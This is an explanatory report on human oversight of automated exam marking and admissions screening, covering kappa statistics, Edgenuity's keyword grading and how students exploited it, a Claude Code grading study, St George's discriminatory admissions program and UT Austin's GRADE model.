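# Human-in-the-loop AI for grading exams and assessing applications: where human judgement can and cannot be preserved

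## How an exam or application is scored, and where a person's judgement enters

Schools, exam boards and admissions offices use software to score, sort or flag written work. Often a person sets, checks or approves what the software does before it takes effect, an arrangement usually called a human in the loop. The practice is older than the current wave of AI. Software already scores essays in the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, and in TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026. Language models are newer. They are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and people can tell them in ordinary words to apply a mark scheme.

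"Human in the loop" can describe someone who marks every script before seeing the software's mark, or someone who looks at a chart of average marks and never opens a script. Williamson reports an argument from legal research that if a person accepts the machine's output without challenging it, the machine has made the decision, even if the person signs it. The label is therefore little help in judging a particular system. It is more useful to ask what the person still decides, which errors they can see, and what record is left.

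Institutions want help with marking because it is slow, expensive and tiring. The *L3 Results 2026 Stakeholder Newsletter* (2026), which accompanied the summer's British exam results, reports more than 17 million scripts and over 72,000 examiners, most of them teachers or former teachers. Individual teachers face much the same pressure. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of an AI grading tool with 19 teachers in Washington state, one of whom, an English teacher, normally took two to three weeks to grade a class's writing. The e-Assessment Association (eAA), a membership body for people who work with assessment technology, adds that markers tire, their standards drift, and they disagree with one another. It has an interest in the matter, but the point is sound, because exam boards would not pay for training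 and monitoring if markers were consistent without them.

An off-the-shelf language model costs little to run, but it may save less than it appears to because somebody has to show that its marks are good enough. Williamson notes that England's exam boards almost never reuse or pre-test a question, so evidence about last year's paper may not apply to this year's.

### One exam answer and one application essay

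If the answer to a one-mark chemistry question is "oxygen", examiners have to settle before live marking starts whether the misspelling "oxigen" or the chemical symbol would also earn the mark. Williamson observes that most of the academic judgement for a question like this goes into writing the question and the mark scheme, and into standardisation, the training in which examiners agree how to apply the scheme. The marker then compares the candidate's answer with what the scheme allows.

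An essay question shifts the judgement to the marker. With some mark schemes, the marker counts the points that earn credit. Essays more often get a levels-based scheme, which describes several standards of performance. The marker decides which description fits best, then picks a mark within that level's range. This requires the marker to understand the argument, and two experienced examiners may defensibly disagree.

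Once the marker has given a mark, few people look at it again. The exam board monitors markers statistically but lacks the time and money to mark every script twice. After results come out, a school can ask for a review. *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives official statistics on three services, which deal with administrative errors, marking, and moderation (the check on marks that schools gave their own students' work). Exam boards take these requests only from schools and colleges, and a review can lower a grade as well as raise it.

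An application essay about working in a team has no correct answer to match. The admissions office decides what it hopes to see, a reader scores the essay against those criteria, and an officer or committee weighs the score alongside school grades and references before making an offer. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a test that shows what such criteria might look like, although its purpose was to give feedback to enrolled students. One question concerns two friends who lead a group project and clash over a strict schedule. Trained raters score each answer from 1 to 5, ignoring spelling and grammar, and a high score requires the student to suggest ways of managing differences.

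On both paths a person can act at five points: writing the criteria, reading the work, giving the score, reviewing flagged cases and deciding the appeal. Software can already do part of the first. In the Washington pilot, the tool also offered to draft the rubric (the written criteria). Of the 13 teachers who answered the survey, more than 60% found the drafts usable, mostly after minor changes, and none reported making major ones. The drafts may have been good, but a competent-looking draft may also discourage people from asking what they would have written themselves, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

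Ofqual does not allow AI to be the sole marker of a regulated exam, so the practical problem in England is where to put the person. Williamson goes through several arrangements, and each has a weak spot:

- Software marks everything and a person checks a sample. If the checker finds a bad mark and nobody can explain it, the board may have to re-mark every answer.
- Software marks everything and a person reviews every mark. This saves no time, and it invites anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on the number a person then gives.
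- A person and the software mark separately, and large differences go to a reviewer. This avoids anchoring. An error that both make will not raise a flag, though.
- Software marks most answers and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Everything then hangs on the flag, and the confidence that language models report is a poor guide to whether they are right. An answer that the software misjudges with high confidence never reaches anyone.

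### Four kinds of scoring software

The simplest software checks each answer against a list of accepted words. For example, it gives one mark to any answer containing "oxygen", or a variant the examiners have allowed, and zero to the rest. The examiners exercise all their judgement when they write this rule, and anyone who can see the rule can argue with it. Its weakness is that the list covers only the answers somebody foresaw.

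A second kind measures features of the text, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary, and weighs them. In its simplest form the predicted mark is a sum,

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_nx_n,$$

where each $x$ is a measured feature and each $b$ its weight. The developers take answers that people have already marked and let the computer find the weights that bring $\hat{y}$ closest to those marks. There may be 1,500 features. Human judgement comes in through the marked answers and through the choice of features, and that choice can go wrong: length often helps to predict the mark, whether or not length is what the examiners wanted to reward.

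A neural network trained on human-marked answers forms its own internal measures of the text instead of using the list of features, and many of these measures do not match anything a person could name. Some developers train a network from scratch, while others fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on marked answers. Either way, the examiners' judgement enters the system only through the marks it learned from.

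The fourth kind is a language model that is given written criteria, perhaps with a few marked examples, and returns a mark. It needs no training for the particular question, which is much of its appeal to exam boards that write new questions every year. But giving the model a mark scheme does not guarantee that it will follow it. Teachers in the Washington pilot found the tool taking points off for things that were not in the rubric, and in one class it scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the teacher had specified 10.

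Williamson's comparison of the systems that learn from data comes down to this:

| System | Can an expert interpret how it produces a mark? | Same answer, same mark every time? | Bias learned from human marking? | Bias from other training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that weighs chosen features | Yes | Yes | Possible | No |
| Neural network trained only on marked answers | No | Yes | Possible | No |
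| Language model fine-tuned on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Possible | Possible |
| Language model given criteria in words | No | Not necessarily | No | Possible |

Word matching is outside the comparison, but its rules are open to inspection and it always repeats itself.

The "no" in the last row for bias learned from human marking holds only if the instructions contain no marked examples, since a few skewed ones could reintroduce it. The "no" for a feature engine refers only to training data. A designer who includes length as a feature introduces a preference for long answers without using any outside data. On the biases a language model brings, Williamson cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted a writer's race or ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's score. The gap between its marks and human marks also varied across groups,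 and the researchers could not tell which aspects of the writing were responsible.

A model can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the models gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but were strongly swayed by which answer came first. Getting the same result from several runs of such a model is therefore not good evidence that the result is right.

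### Measuring agreement with human marks

Developers usually defend a scoring system by comparing its marks with a person's. The plainest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which both give the same mark:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{answers with identical marks}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The trouble is that two markers will agree fairly often by luck, especially if most answers deserve the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

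$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k h_k m_k$$

Here $h_k$ and $m_k$ are the shares of answers to which the human and the machine, respectively, give mark $k$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two marked independently but each still gave each mark at the same rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A useless marking machine and a moderately useful one can agree with a human marker equally often. Suppose 100 students answer a question and 90 of them deserve a pass. A machine that passes everybody agrees with the human on 90 answers, so $p_o = 0.9$, but it does not separate good answers from bad ones. The human passes 90% and the machine 100%, which gives $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, and kappa is $(0.9 - 0.9)/(1 - 0.9) = 0$. A second machine passes 85 of the 90 good answers and fails 5 of the 10 bad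 ones. It also agrees with the human 90% of the time, but now $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ and kappa is about 0.44.

In practice, percentage agreement can be much higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Norman and colleagues found that about 85% agreement on one widely used set of comparisons corresponded to a kappa of roughly 0.48. Similar figures therefore need careful interpretation. For example, eAA quotes an assessment project with more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. That result may be excellent, but readers can't tell without knowing the spread of marks.

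Kappa misleads in the other direction when one result is very common. If 98 of 100 answers deserve a pass, and the machine wrongly fails one and wrongly passes another, agreement is 98% but kappa is only 0.49. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided test sets. A full table of human marks against machine marks is safer than any single number and takes little space.

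For marks on a scale it matters how far apart the two markers are. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

To get $D_o$, take the gap between the human's mark and the machine's on each answer, square it, and average over all the answers. $D_e$ is the average to expect by chance, if the machine gave out the same marks in random order. Other versions weigh the gaps differently, but essay scoring most often squares them, which counts a difference of three marks nine times as much as a difference of one.

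Weighted kappa can also mislead, because it can be high even when the machine marks every essay lower than the human does. For example, a human might mark 100 essays on a scale from 0 to 5, giving each mark from 1 to 5 to 20 essays, while the machine gives every essay one mark less. The two never agree exactly, but the average squared difference is 1, against 5 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, which most people would consider very good. If the pass mark is 3, the machine fails 20 students whom the human passed.

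In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 essays, including 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On the ENEM essays, the models' correlations with the human scores were similar, all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating each model against a set of human-scored essays removed most of the offset, so an institution can correct the problem, but only if it knows to check for it. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of work from 2022 to August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially and that researchers reported it inconsistently. This often makes such offsets hard to detect from published studies.

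### Why agreement does not show what the marks measure

The construct is the knowledge or ability an assessment is meant to measure. Spelling is part of the construct in a test of written English, but not in a test of teamwork. Validity is, roughly, how well the evidence supports reading a mark as a measure of the construct. Agreement with human markers is only part of that evidence.

If the better essays in a year group also happen to be longer, a program that counts words will agree quite well with the examiners while measuring nothing they care about. The agreement will last until students find out and start padding their essays. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier experiment on a neural-network scorer in which pasting a second copy of an essay after the first raised the average score by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Williamson concludes that a developer whose only evidence is agreement can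 claim only that the software predicts the marks people would have given. Predicting those marks well has little value if they were poor to begin with.

Walsh and Ivan's own results are more encouraging. Their system, built by a test company to reward evidence of personal skills, combines language models with an interpretable formula. It gave slightly lower scores to answers whose text was duplicated and penalised off-topic answers heavily. It was also robust to random spelling errors in up to about 30% of characters, far more than any real student would make. One stock sentence about acting in a respectful and non-judgemental manner raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28. The company was testing its own product, and a coached applicant might find more effective sentences. Still, the results are good evidence that design matters and that a language-model scorer need not reward length.

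It is harder to establish whether a model applies each criterion separately. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the internal activity of 25 small open models as they scored 75 answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English. For the longer tasks, the researchers found partly distinct internal directions for grammar, vocabulary and other criteria. They then pushed the models along those directions. If the models applied the criteria separately, pushing on grammar should have affected the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than pushing on vocabulary. The advantage was only about 2% of the effect, and it was undetectable in all ten comparisons that used reliably measured criteria. These models lacked the extra training that commercial ones receive, so the finding may not extend to the systems schools buy. Human raters also let a general impression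 influence their separate scores, but a model's printed breakdown of marks for grammar, vocabulary and relevance does not prove that it assessed the three separately.

### What makes a mark auditable

A mark is auditable if its record lets an outsider reconstruct how it was reached and test whether it was right. For a mark based on a word list, the record can be just the answer, the list and the date. A language model's mark needs a longer record, including the exact instructions, the model version and settings, the raw output, and any change a person made and why. If the record keeps only the final mark, nobody can find out later whether the reviewer ever disagreed with the model's original mark.

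A language model's written reasons for a mark are a poor substitute for a log of how it produced the mark. Williamson warns that these reasons need not match that process and may sound plausible while hiding a bias. They can still help a reviewer find the relevant passage in an essay.

Models also change while people are relying on them. In Sunkavalli's study, harshness shifted in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000, and one provider withdrew a model during the study. Sunkavalli had stored the full text of every request and response, so that model's scores can still be inspected, though nobody without access to the model can rerun them. A university that kept only the final scores would have no such record to show a rejected applicant.

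One objection is that this holds machines to a standard no human marker meets. Nobody can fully explain why an examiner gave 14 and not 15, and Williamson cites philosophers who regard the demand on AI as a double standard. She also reports a reply from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who argues that institutions do not rely on individual judgement alone. In marking, they add training, common standards, monitoring and review because individuals are fallible and opaque. That seems right for a large exam board. It is less convincing for a lone teacher or a hurried reader of application essays, who may leave no more of a record than the software does.

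## Edgenuity: scoring short answers by lists of keywords

Edgenuity is an American platform that sells schools ready-made online courses, with videos, assignments and tests. In the autumn of 2020, when Los Angeles schools were teaching entirely online, a 12-year-old called Lazare Simmons used it for his first history homework and got 50 out of 100. According to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, the mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, and his mother, Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, realised that no teacher had read them. She compared his answers with the correct ones, which Edgenuity displayed at the end of each assignment, and concluded that the software was checking for particular words.

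She was right, and the company's help pages explained the rule. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule for some questions: an answer with none of the keywords earned 0%, and an answer with at least one earned 100%. On other questions, the score was a percentage that depended on how many keywords the answer contained, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*, which cites a report in The Verge, a technology news site.

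From then on Lazare wrote two full sentences followed by a string of relevant words, and got 100%. *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, prints his answer to a question about how Constantinople's location made it rich. The two sentences mention the Black Sea, Europe, Asia Minor and trade routes, and the words after them are "Profit Diversity Spain Gaul China India Africa". The sentences are a decent answer for a seventh grader, and a teacher might well have given them full marks, but nobody could tell from the score whether the sentences or the list had earned it.

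Two other students told The Verge that they often pasted the question into the answer box, since it was likely to contain a keyword, and one of them got full credit nearly every time. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* points out that short answers were only a small part of the work the platform set. The effect on anyone's final grade may therefore have been modest.

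### One question under the rule

Take the question of what advantage Constantinople's location gave the Byzantine Empire, and suppose the keywords are *trade*, *wealth*, *ship* and *Asia*. (This list is made up for illustration.) If $K$ is the set of keywords and $A$ the set of words in the answer, the all-or-nothing version of the rule is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } |A \cap K| \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

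and the simplest form of the proportional version is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{|A \cap K|}{|K|}.$$

Three invented answers would score as follows:

| Answer | All-or-nothing | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
| "Merchants sailing from the Black Sea had to pass the city, so its rulers could tax their cargoes." | 0 | 0 |
| "It was a long way from the sea, so nobody could trade there." | 100 | 25 |
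| "trade wealth ship Asia" | 100 | 100 |

The first answer is correct but scores zero, because the student wrote "merchants" and "sailing" where the list has "trade" and "ship". The second gets the geography wrong and denies that there was trade, but it earns credit for containing the word "trade". The third scores highest under both versions, although it makes no claim.

Examiners could lengthen the list. If they add *merchants* and *tax*, the first answer gets full marks under the all-or-nothing rule, but each added word also gives wrong answers another way to get full marks. Under the proportional rule, a student who makes the point well in one set of words loses marks for omitting the alternatives on a longer list. With six keywords, the first answer scores 33, the second scores 17, and a bare list of all six words still scores 100.

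The rule is easy to audit, since anyone with the list can name the word that earned a score. Dana Simmons worked out most of how the scoring works without access to the software. An audit of the second answer would take a few seconds and would show both that the software applied the rule correctly and that the student did not know where Constantinople was.

The rule checks whether the student typed one of the listed words. When the answer is "oxygen", this is very close to checking whether the student knows the answer, so a word list is a sensible way to mark it. To answer a question about an advantage, the student has to connect a fact about the city with a consequence, and a list of separate words cannot represent that connection.

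Like the length of an essay, the listed words may have tracked understanding fairly well until students learned the rule. The usual remedy is to keep the rule secret, which conflicts with letting outsiders check the marks. But some criteria still work when they are public. If a mark scheme requires students to explain how the city's position brought trade and how trade brought power, a student who reads it in advance and does so has learned some history.

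Curmudgucation argues that children soon stop writing in earnest for software that cannot read. This answers defenders of automated scoring, who sometimes say that students like Lazare were not answering in good faith. Dana Simmons made a different complaint, that her son was getting an A+ because his parents had graduate degrees and an interest in technology. Her complaint seems to me at least as serious for fairness, because parents' education helped determine who found out how the scoring worked, even though Edgenuity had not made it one of the criteria.

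### What a teacher would have had to read

Edgenuity responded in a statement to the NPR programme Here and Now that the scores were only guidance for teachers and should not "supplant" their grading. Teachers could open an answer and override its score, so a person was formally in the loop. Students told reporters that teachers did not seem to be looking at the answers. Their accounts are weak evidence of what happened across 20,000 schools, but they are plausible.

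A teacher would have had to read the answers scored zero to catch the first error in the table, and the answers given full marks to catch the other two. Under the all-or-nothing rule, every answer gets one of those two scores, so the teacher would have had to read them all. With 150 students and four short answers a week, that is 600 answers a week, and the guidance saves time only if the teacher skips some of them.

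A teacher taking a shortcut would most likely check only the low scores, and students would encourage this by complaining about undeserved zeros but not undeserved 100s. The teacher would correct the scores of some good answers that used unlisted words, but would miss strings of keywords that had earned high scores. Class averages would not reveal the problem either, because students who had learned the trick would score about as well as students who had learned the history.

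School guidance from before and after 2020 gives some idea of where teachers focused. Los Angeles Unified School District's *Blended Learning Site Coordinator Reference Handbook*, written for 2019–20 courses that mixed classroom and online teaching, left the final grade to the teacher's discretion but told teachers to use the platform's running grade in progress reports. Under this guidance, teachers applied their judgement at the end, to a total that the software had calculated from many small scores and that didn't show which answers deserved a second look.

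Cardenas's *Edgenuity Teacher Handbook*, a 2023–24 guide for one high school, describes coloured alerts that take teachers to work with no score yet, assessments a student has failed on every attempt, and locked tests. A short answer that already has full marks fits none of these categories. IsDown's *Imagine Edgenuity Scoring Alerts Appearing for Auto-Graded Activities* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, carries an April 2026 notice in which the company treated scoring alerts on automatically graded work as a fault. This doesn't prove what teachers in Los Angeles saw in 2020, but it suggests that the platform normally alerts teachers to work the software has not scored, and that teachers who want to check work it has scored must look for it themselves.

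### Right answers that were not on the list

Makers of simpler quiz software often warn teachers about the opposite error, a correct answer that is missing from the list. VUMC's *Short Answer Questions*, a help page from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, says that the system can credit a misspelling only if it is listed, and suggests considering another type of question. The platform in UT Austin's *Basic Question Types* is stricter and requires keywords to match exactly, including capital letters, so a student could lose the mark by typing "oxygen" where the list has "Oxygen".

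Texas showed in September 2026 that this kind of error can affect thousands of students in a large exam. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that content experts at the state's education agency reviewed answers in which students had typed a number, a word or a short phrase. About 27,200 students received extra credit on the reading tests for grades six to eight or on the first high-school English exam. The extra credit affected 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams.

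These answers had not gone through the state's automated scoring engine, which handles longer responses. With answers this short, a fixed list or key can easily miss a correct one that nobody foresaw. Whether a misspelling should count, for instance, depends on whether the question is meant to test spelling. Software cannot determine this from the answer alone, so someone has to decide it before or after the exam.

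Short typed answers are easier for people to review than longer ones because thousands of students may type the same few variants. An exam body can list the rejected answers by frequency, have an expert rule on each one, and apply the ruling to everyone who typed it. A teacher checking essays, or even two-sentence answers about Constantinople, has to judge each one separately. If only one kind of automated scoring were to get routine expert review, it could be this one, since the review would take little work.

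The 1.7% counts exams whose scores rose, and each exam contains many answers, so it is not an error rate for the scoring. It also does not measure how many students got credit for a listed word they had used wrongly. The corrections were small, but they improved the ratings of nine schools and five districts under the state's A-to-F system. One middle school in Galveston, which had first received a D, went up six points to 75. Texas reviews its scores every year, so the correction did not depend on a student noticing the mistake and appealing.

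### Whether a language model escapes the problem

A language model can connect "merchants sailing past" with trade without a list of accepted words, so the first error in the Constantinople table should become rarer. It is less clear whether the other two will disappear. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) is useful here because it records individual disputed marks as well as averages.

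AlGhamdi teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. Sixty students agreed to let Claude Code, an Anthropic tool built mainly for programming, mark their handwritten midterm. The exam was worth 20 marks, and they answered it in a mixture of English and Arabic. Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, used a mark scheme with model answers and rules for partial credit. It marked all 60 papers in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi had already marked 35 of them without seeing the AI's marks. Twenty of these were used to measure how closely the two sets of marks agreed, and Claude Code marked the other 15 again a week later to measure its consistency.

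The two runs on the 15 papers gave similar totals, and no student moved across a grade boundary. On the 20 papers, the AI's totals correlated with the human ones at 0.97 but were 0.68 marks higher on average. Both figures were calculated after AlGhamdi had reviewed the disagreements and corrected some marks. Before that, the average gap was 1.13 marks. The two markers gave the same mark on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers and on 65% of the short written ones.

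Of 440 separate marks on the 20 papers, 116 differed by half a mark or more. AlGhamdi went back to the mark scheme and logged 19 decisions, which the paper calls adjustments although one of them changed nothing:

| Decision | Number | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Overrule the AI | 7 | Five cases of keyword matching, one misread correction on a multiple-choice question, one misread drawing |
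| Raise the human mark to match the AI's | 8 | Six written answers and two parts of a drawing question had received too little credit |
| Raise the human mark for other reasons | 3 | One student had drawn the right shapes in the wrong plane |
| Keep the human mark | 1 | The AI had given full marks to a drawing with an error |

All five keyword cases concern maps, the greyscale images designers use to tell rendering software how a surface should look. On a roughness map, for example, black means smooth and white means rough. One part of the question asked students what the grey values represent. One student described how the maps look, using words such as "smooth" and "rough", but did not explain how the software interprets the values. Claude Code gave the answer full marks and AlGhamdi gave it zero. The same thing happened on two other papers. In total, AlGhamdi took 3.5 marks away from the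 five answers.

So a much more capable system made a milder version of Edgenuity's error, even with a mark scheme that clearly set out what the student had to explain. The error may be related to the way language models can reward length and vocabulary when marking essays. AlGhamdi calls the pattern in the results "keyword matching", but there is no sign that Claude Code was literally searching for words. A proper test of the cause would be to rewrite the same answers with the vocabulary removed and the explanation kept, or the reverse, and see which change affected the mark. Answers written deliberately to mislead a grader can also fool a system that reads language.

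The exam may have contributed too. Most of the written questions, including the one about maps, told students to answer "using clear bullet points and key terms", which comes close to inviting them to list vocabulary. A human marker can treat that instruction as a matter of style, but it is less clear how software should score a short list of the right terms when the exam asked for short answers that use them.

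AlGhamdi also raised eight human marks. On the same question about maps, AlGhamdi had given another student's brief answers zero, while Claude Code had given them half a mark each. On a second reading, AlGhamdi decided that the explanation was there, if only implicitly, and accepted the AI's marks. The AI had also given half a mark in two of the five keyword cases on another paper, but AlGhamdi decided that those answers contained only vocabulary and no explanation. It is hard to tell a compressed explanation from a few well-chosen words, and a second lecturer might have decided differently.

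AlGhamdi wrote the mark scheme, marked the papers, and then decided who had been right, without a second lecturer and knowing which mark was whose. This could have biased the review towards defending the original mark, or towards the AI's mark once AlGhamdi had seen it. The counts of seven and eight are therefore one expert's considered opinion and shouldn't be used to rank human against machine. They are still useful because the log gives both original marks, the final mark and the reason for each decision, so a reader can disagree with a particular one. An earlier version of the log listed only 14 decisions because it left out five about drawings, and the paper's limitations section still gives the old number.

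AlGhamdi found the keyword errors by comparing the AI's marks with marks given blind. Another 25 students had only the AI's marks, which AlGhamdi reviewed by looking at every grade report and spot-checking some papers. Claude Code flagged 46 of the 60 papers for human attention, but mostly because the total was within two marks of a grade boundary, which has little to do with whether a student's explanation was empty. If keyword errors were as common among those 25 students' papers as among the ones AlGhamdi had marked, between two and four would contain one, though this is a rough guess from a small sample. A reviewer could still have caught these errors by reading the answers afresh, but would first have seen the grade report's fluent account of why each answer deserved credit. Students could demand a full re-mark without giving a reason, which protects anyone marked too low, but a student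 who gained an extra mark for writing "smooth" and "rough" had no incentive to ask for one.

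## Medical and graduate admissions: criteria learned from past decisions and criteria set by staff

An examiner who writes a keyword list has to decide what a good answer contains. Admissions offices often have no such explicit criteria to give a computer, because their readers have never agreed in writing on what makes a good applicant. They do have years of past decisions, which a program can learn to copy.

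### St George's: a program that copied its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London began to automate its screening of applications in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school's vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, who read applications himself, wanted to save time and make selection more consistent. The school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone and made offers to some 70% of those it interviewed, so most rejections came before the interview.

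Franglen studied his colleagues' choices, turned them into rules for a program and adjusted the rules until its results matched theirs. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial, reported that the program's gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's by 1979. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

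IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score and being a woman added three on average, in a system where lower scores were better. *A racist episode* (Collier, 2020) describes an example from November 1986. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked William Evans, an administrator who was entering applications, to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. Evans then changed the entry to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. The first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two reported penalties, which is reassuring because Collier wrote his account 34 years later.

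Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. Its 1988 report concluded that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their race or sex. A minister told MPs that the school had accepted the finding and revised its procedures (UK Parliament, *St George's Medical School*). The school also offered places to three people it had rejected.

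The match with the panel had persuaded the school that the program could replace human selectors, but it could not have shown whether the program was fair. If the number of interviews was fixed, giving 60 of them to the applicants who had wrongly missed out would have taken 60 from other people, changing 120 decisions out of 2,000. A fair program could therefore have agreed with the biased panel on 94% of decisions. This comparison is rough because the school's figure was a correlation between gradings, but it shows that a fair program and a biased one could both closely match the panel.

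People at the school had several chances to notice the bias. Evans raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee reviewed the program and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum reports that Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. If he did, he was defending the rules by citing the data that had made them biased. According to the school's account in *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), nobody raised the racial element during its reviews.

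Interviewers could not easily catch the error because they met only applicants who had passed the program's screening. Collier had noticed a handwritten number on those applicants' forms and wrote several letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. The only reply did not answer the question.

The make-up of the student body did not reveal the bias either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many non-white students got in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill empty places after exam results come out. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, against 11% of Caucasian entrants. They had the grades, but the program had kept some of them from getting in by the ordinary route. Finding the bias in admissions statistics would have required interview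 rates for each group of applicants, which nobody was collecting.

The bias could be proved because Franglen had written it into the program. When people screen applications by hand, each can give a different reason for each rejection, and an investigator has to infer prejudice from the pattern. With the program, the commission could read the penalties, and Collier could rerun an application with two entries changed. But the program did all the initial selection for four years before anyone outside the small group who knew its contents tested it this way. Lowry and Macpherson report the commission's view that everyone who takes part in selection must find out what a program contains, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage.

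### GRADE: predicting the committee's decision

Franglen entered the penalties by hand. The designers of a statistical model instead fit its weights to past decisions, so they can copy a preference from those decisions without writing it down.

In 2013 the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began using such a model to help select doctoral students. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe how they built it. The department traditionally gave every application at least two full reviews of 10 to 30 minutes each. With almost three times as many applicants as in the early 1990s, these reviews would have taken an estimated 700 hours of faculty time a year.

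GRADE used grades, GRE scores, research area, preferred supervisor and previous universities. It represented each university partly by how often the department had admitted its applicants and partly by whether the department's professors rated it "elite", "good" or "other". For recommendation letters, the software reduced words to their stems, dropped common ones and pooled the rest without regard to order. It then compressed them into 50 numbers based on which words tended to occur together. Letters containing "best", "award" or "research" were associated with admission, and those containing "good", "class" or "programming" with rejection.

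The researchers also tried the applicants' statements of purpose but left them out because they did not improve the predictions. Publications and awards were missing because the software could not reliably extract them. The names and reputations of the people who wrote the letters were also missing.

The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability of admission:

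$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top x}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of an applicant's features and $w$ the list of their weights. The computer chose the weights that best fitted 1,467 decisions from 2009 to 2012, by minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for an applicant the committee admitted and $-1$ for one it rejected. The first part measures how badly the model fits those decisions. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and it pushes a weight to exactly zero unless the feature improves the fit enough to pay for itself. Only 58 of 427 weights survived, few enough for a person to read through.

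These weights describe the committee's decisions, which were not always judgements of quality. For example, applicants in machine learning and robotics had a lower predicted chance of admission because many strong people applied in those areas. The department also wanted different numbers of students in different fields each year.

GRADE converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, like the ones professors gave, and the score determined how closely somebody had to read the file. In 2013 the 588 applications fell into these groups:

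| GRADE score | Applications | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A check took roughly four minutes, about a fifth as long as a full review. Reviewers were supposed to look for information the model did not have, such as publications or an unusual background, and to do a full review if they disagreed with the score. The committee gave 103 applications a second round of review and settled the final list at a meeting. People made every decision, but for 70% of applicants the default was a low score and a short check.

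Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549, a saving of 74%. The estimate leaves out 150 extra reviews by committee members who had not followed the chair's instructions. At 20 minutes each, these would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%. The estimate also assumes that GRADE made each full review about 25% quicker. Even so, the committee almost certainly saved a lot of time.

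The evidence that it lost nothing in quality is weaker. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, while rejecting everyone would have matched 84.4%. The paper's better argument is that the model could identify about half of the rejected applicants while wrongly including almost nobody the committee admitted. But the committee had seen GRADE's scores before deciding, so if a low score led a reviewer to skim a good file and reject it, the rejection would count as a correct prediction. The 2012 trial was a much cleaner test because reviewers had not seen the scores, but the paper's accuracy figures are all from 2013.

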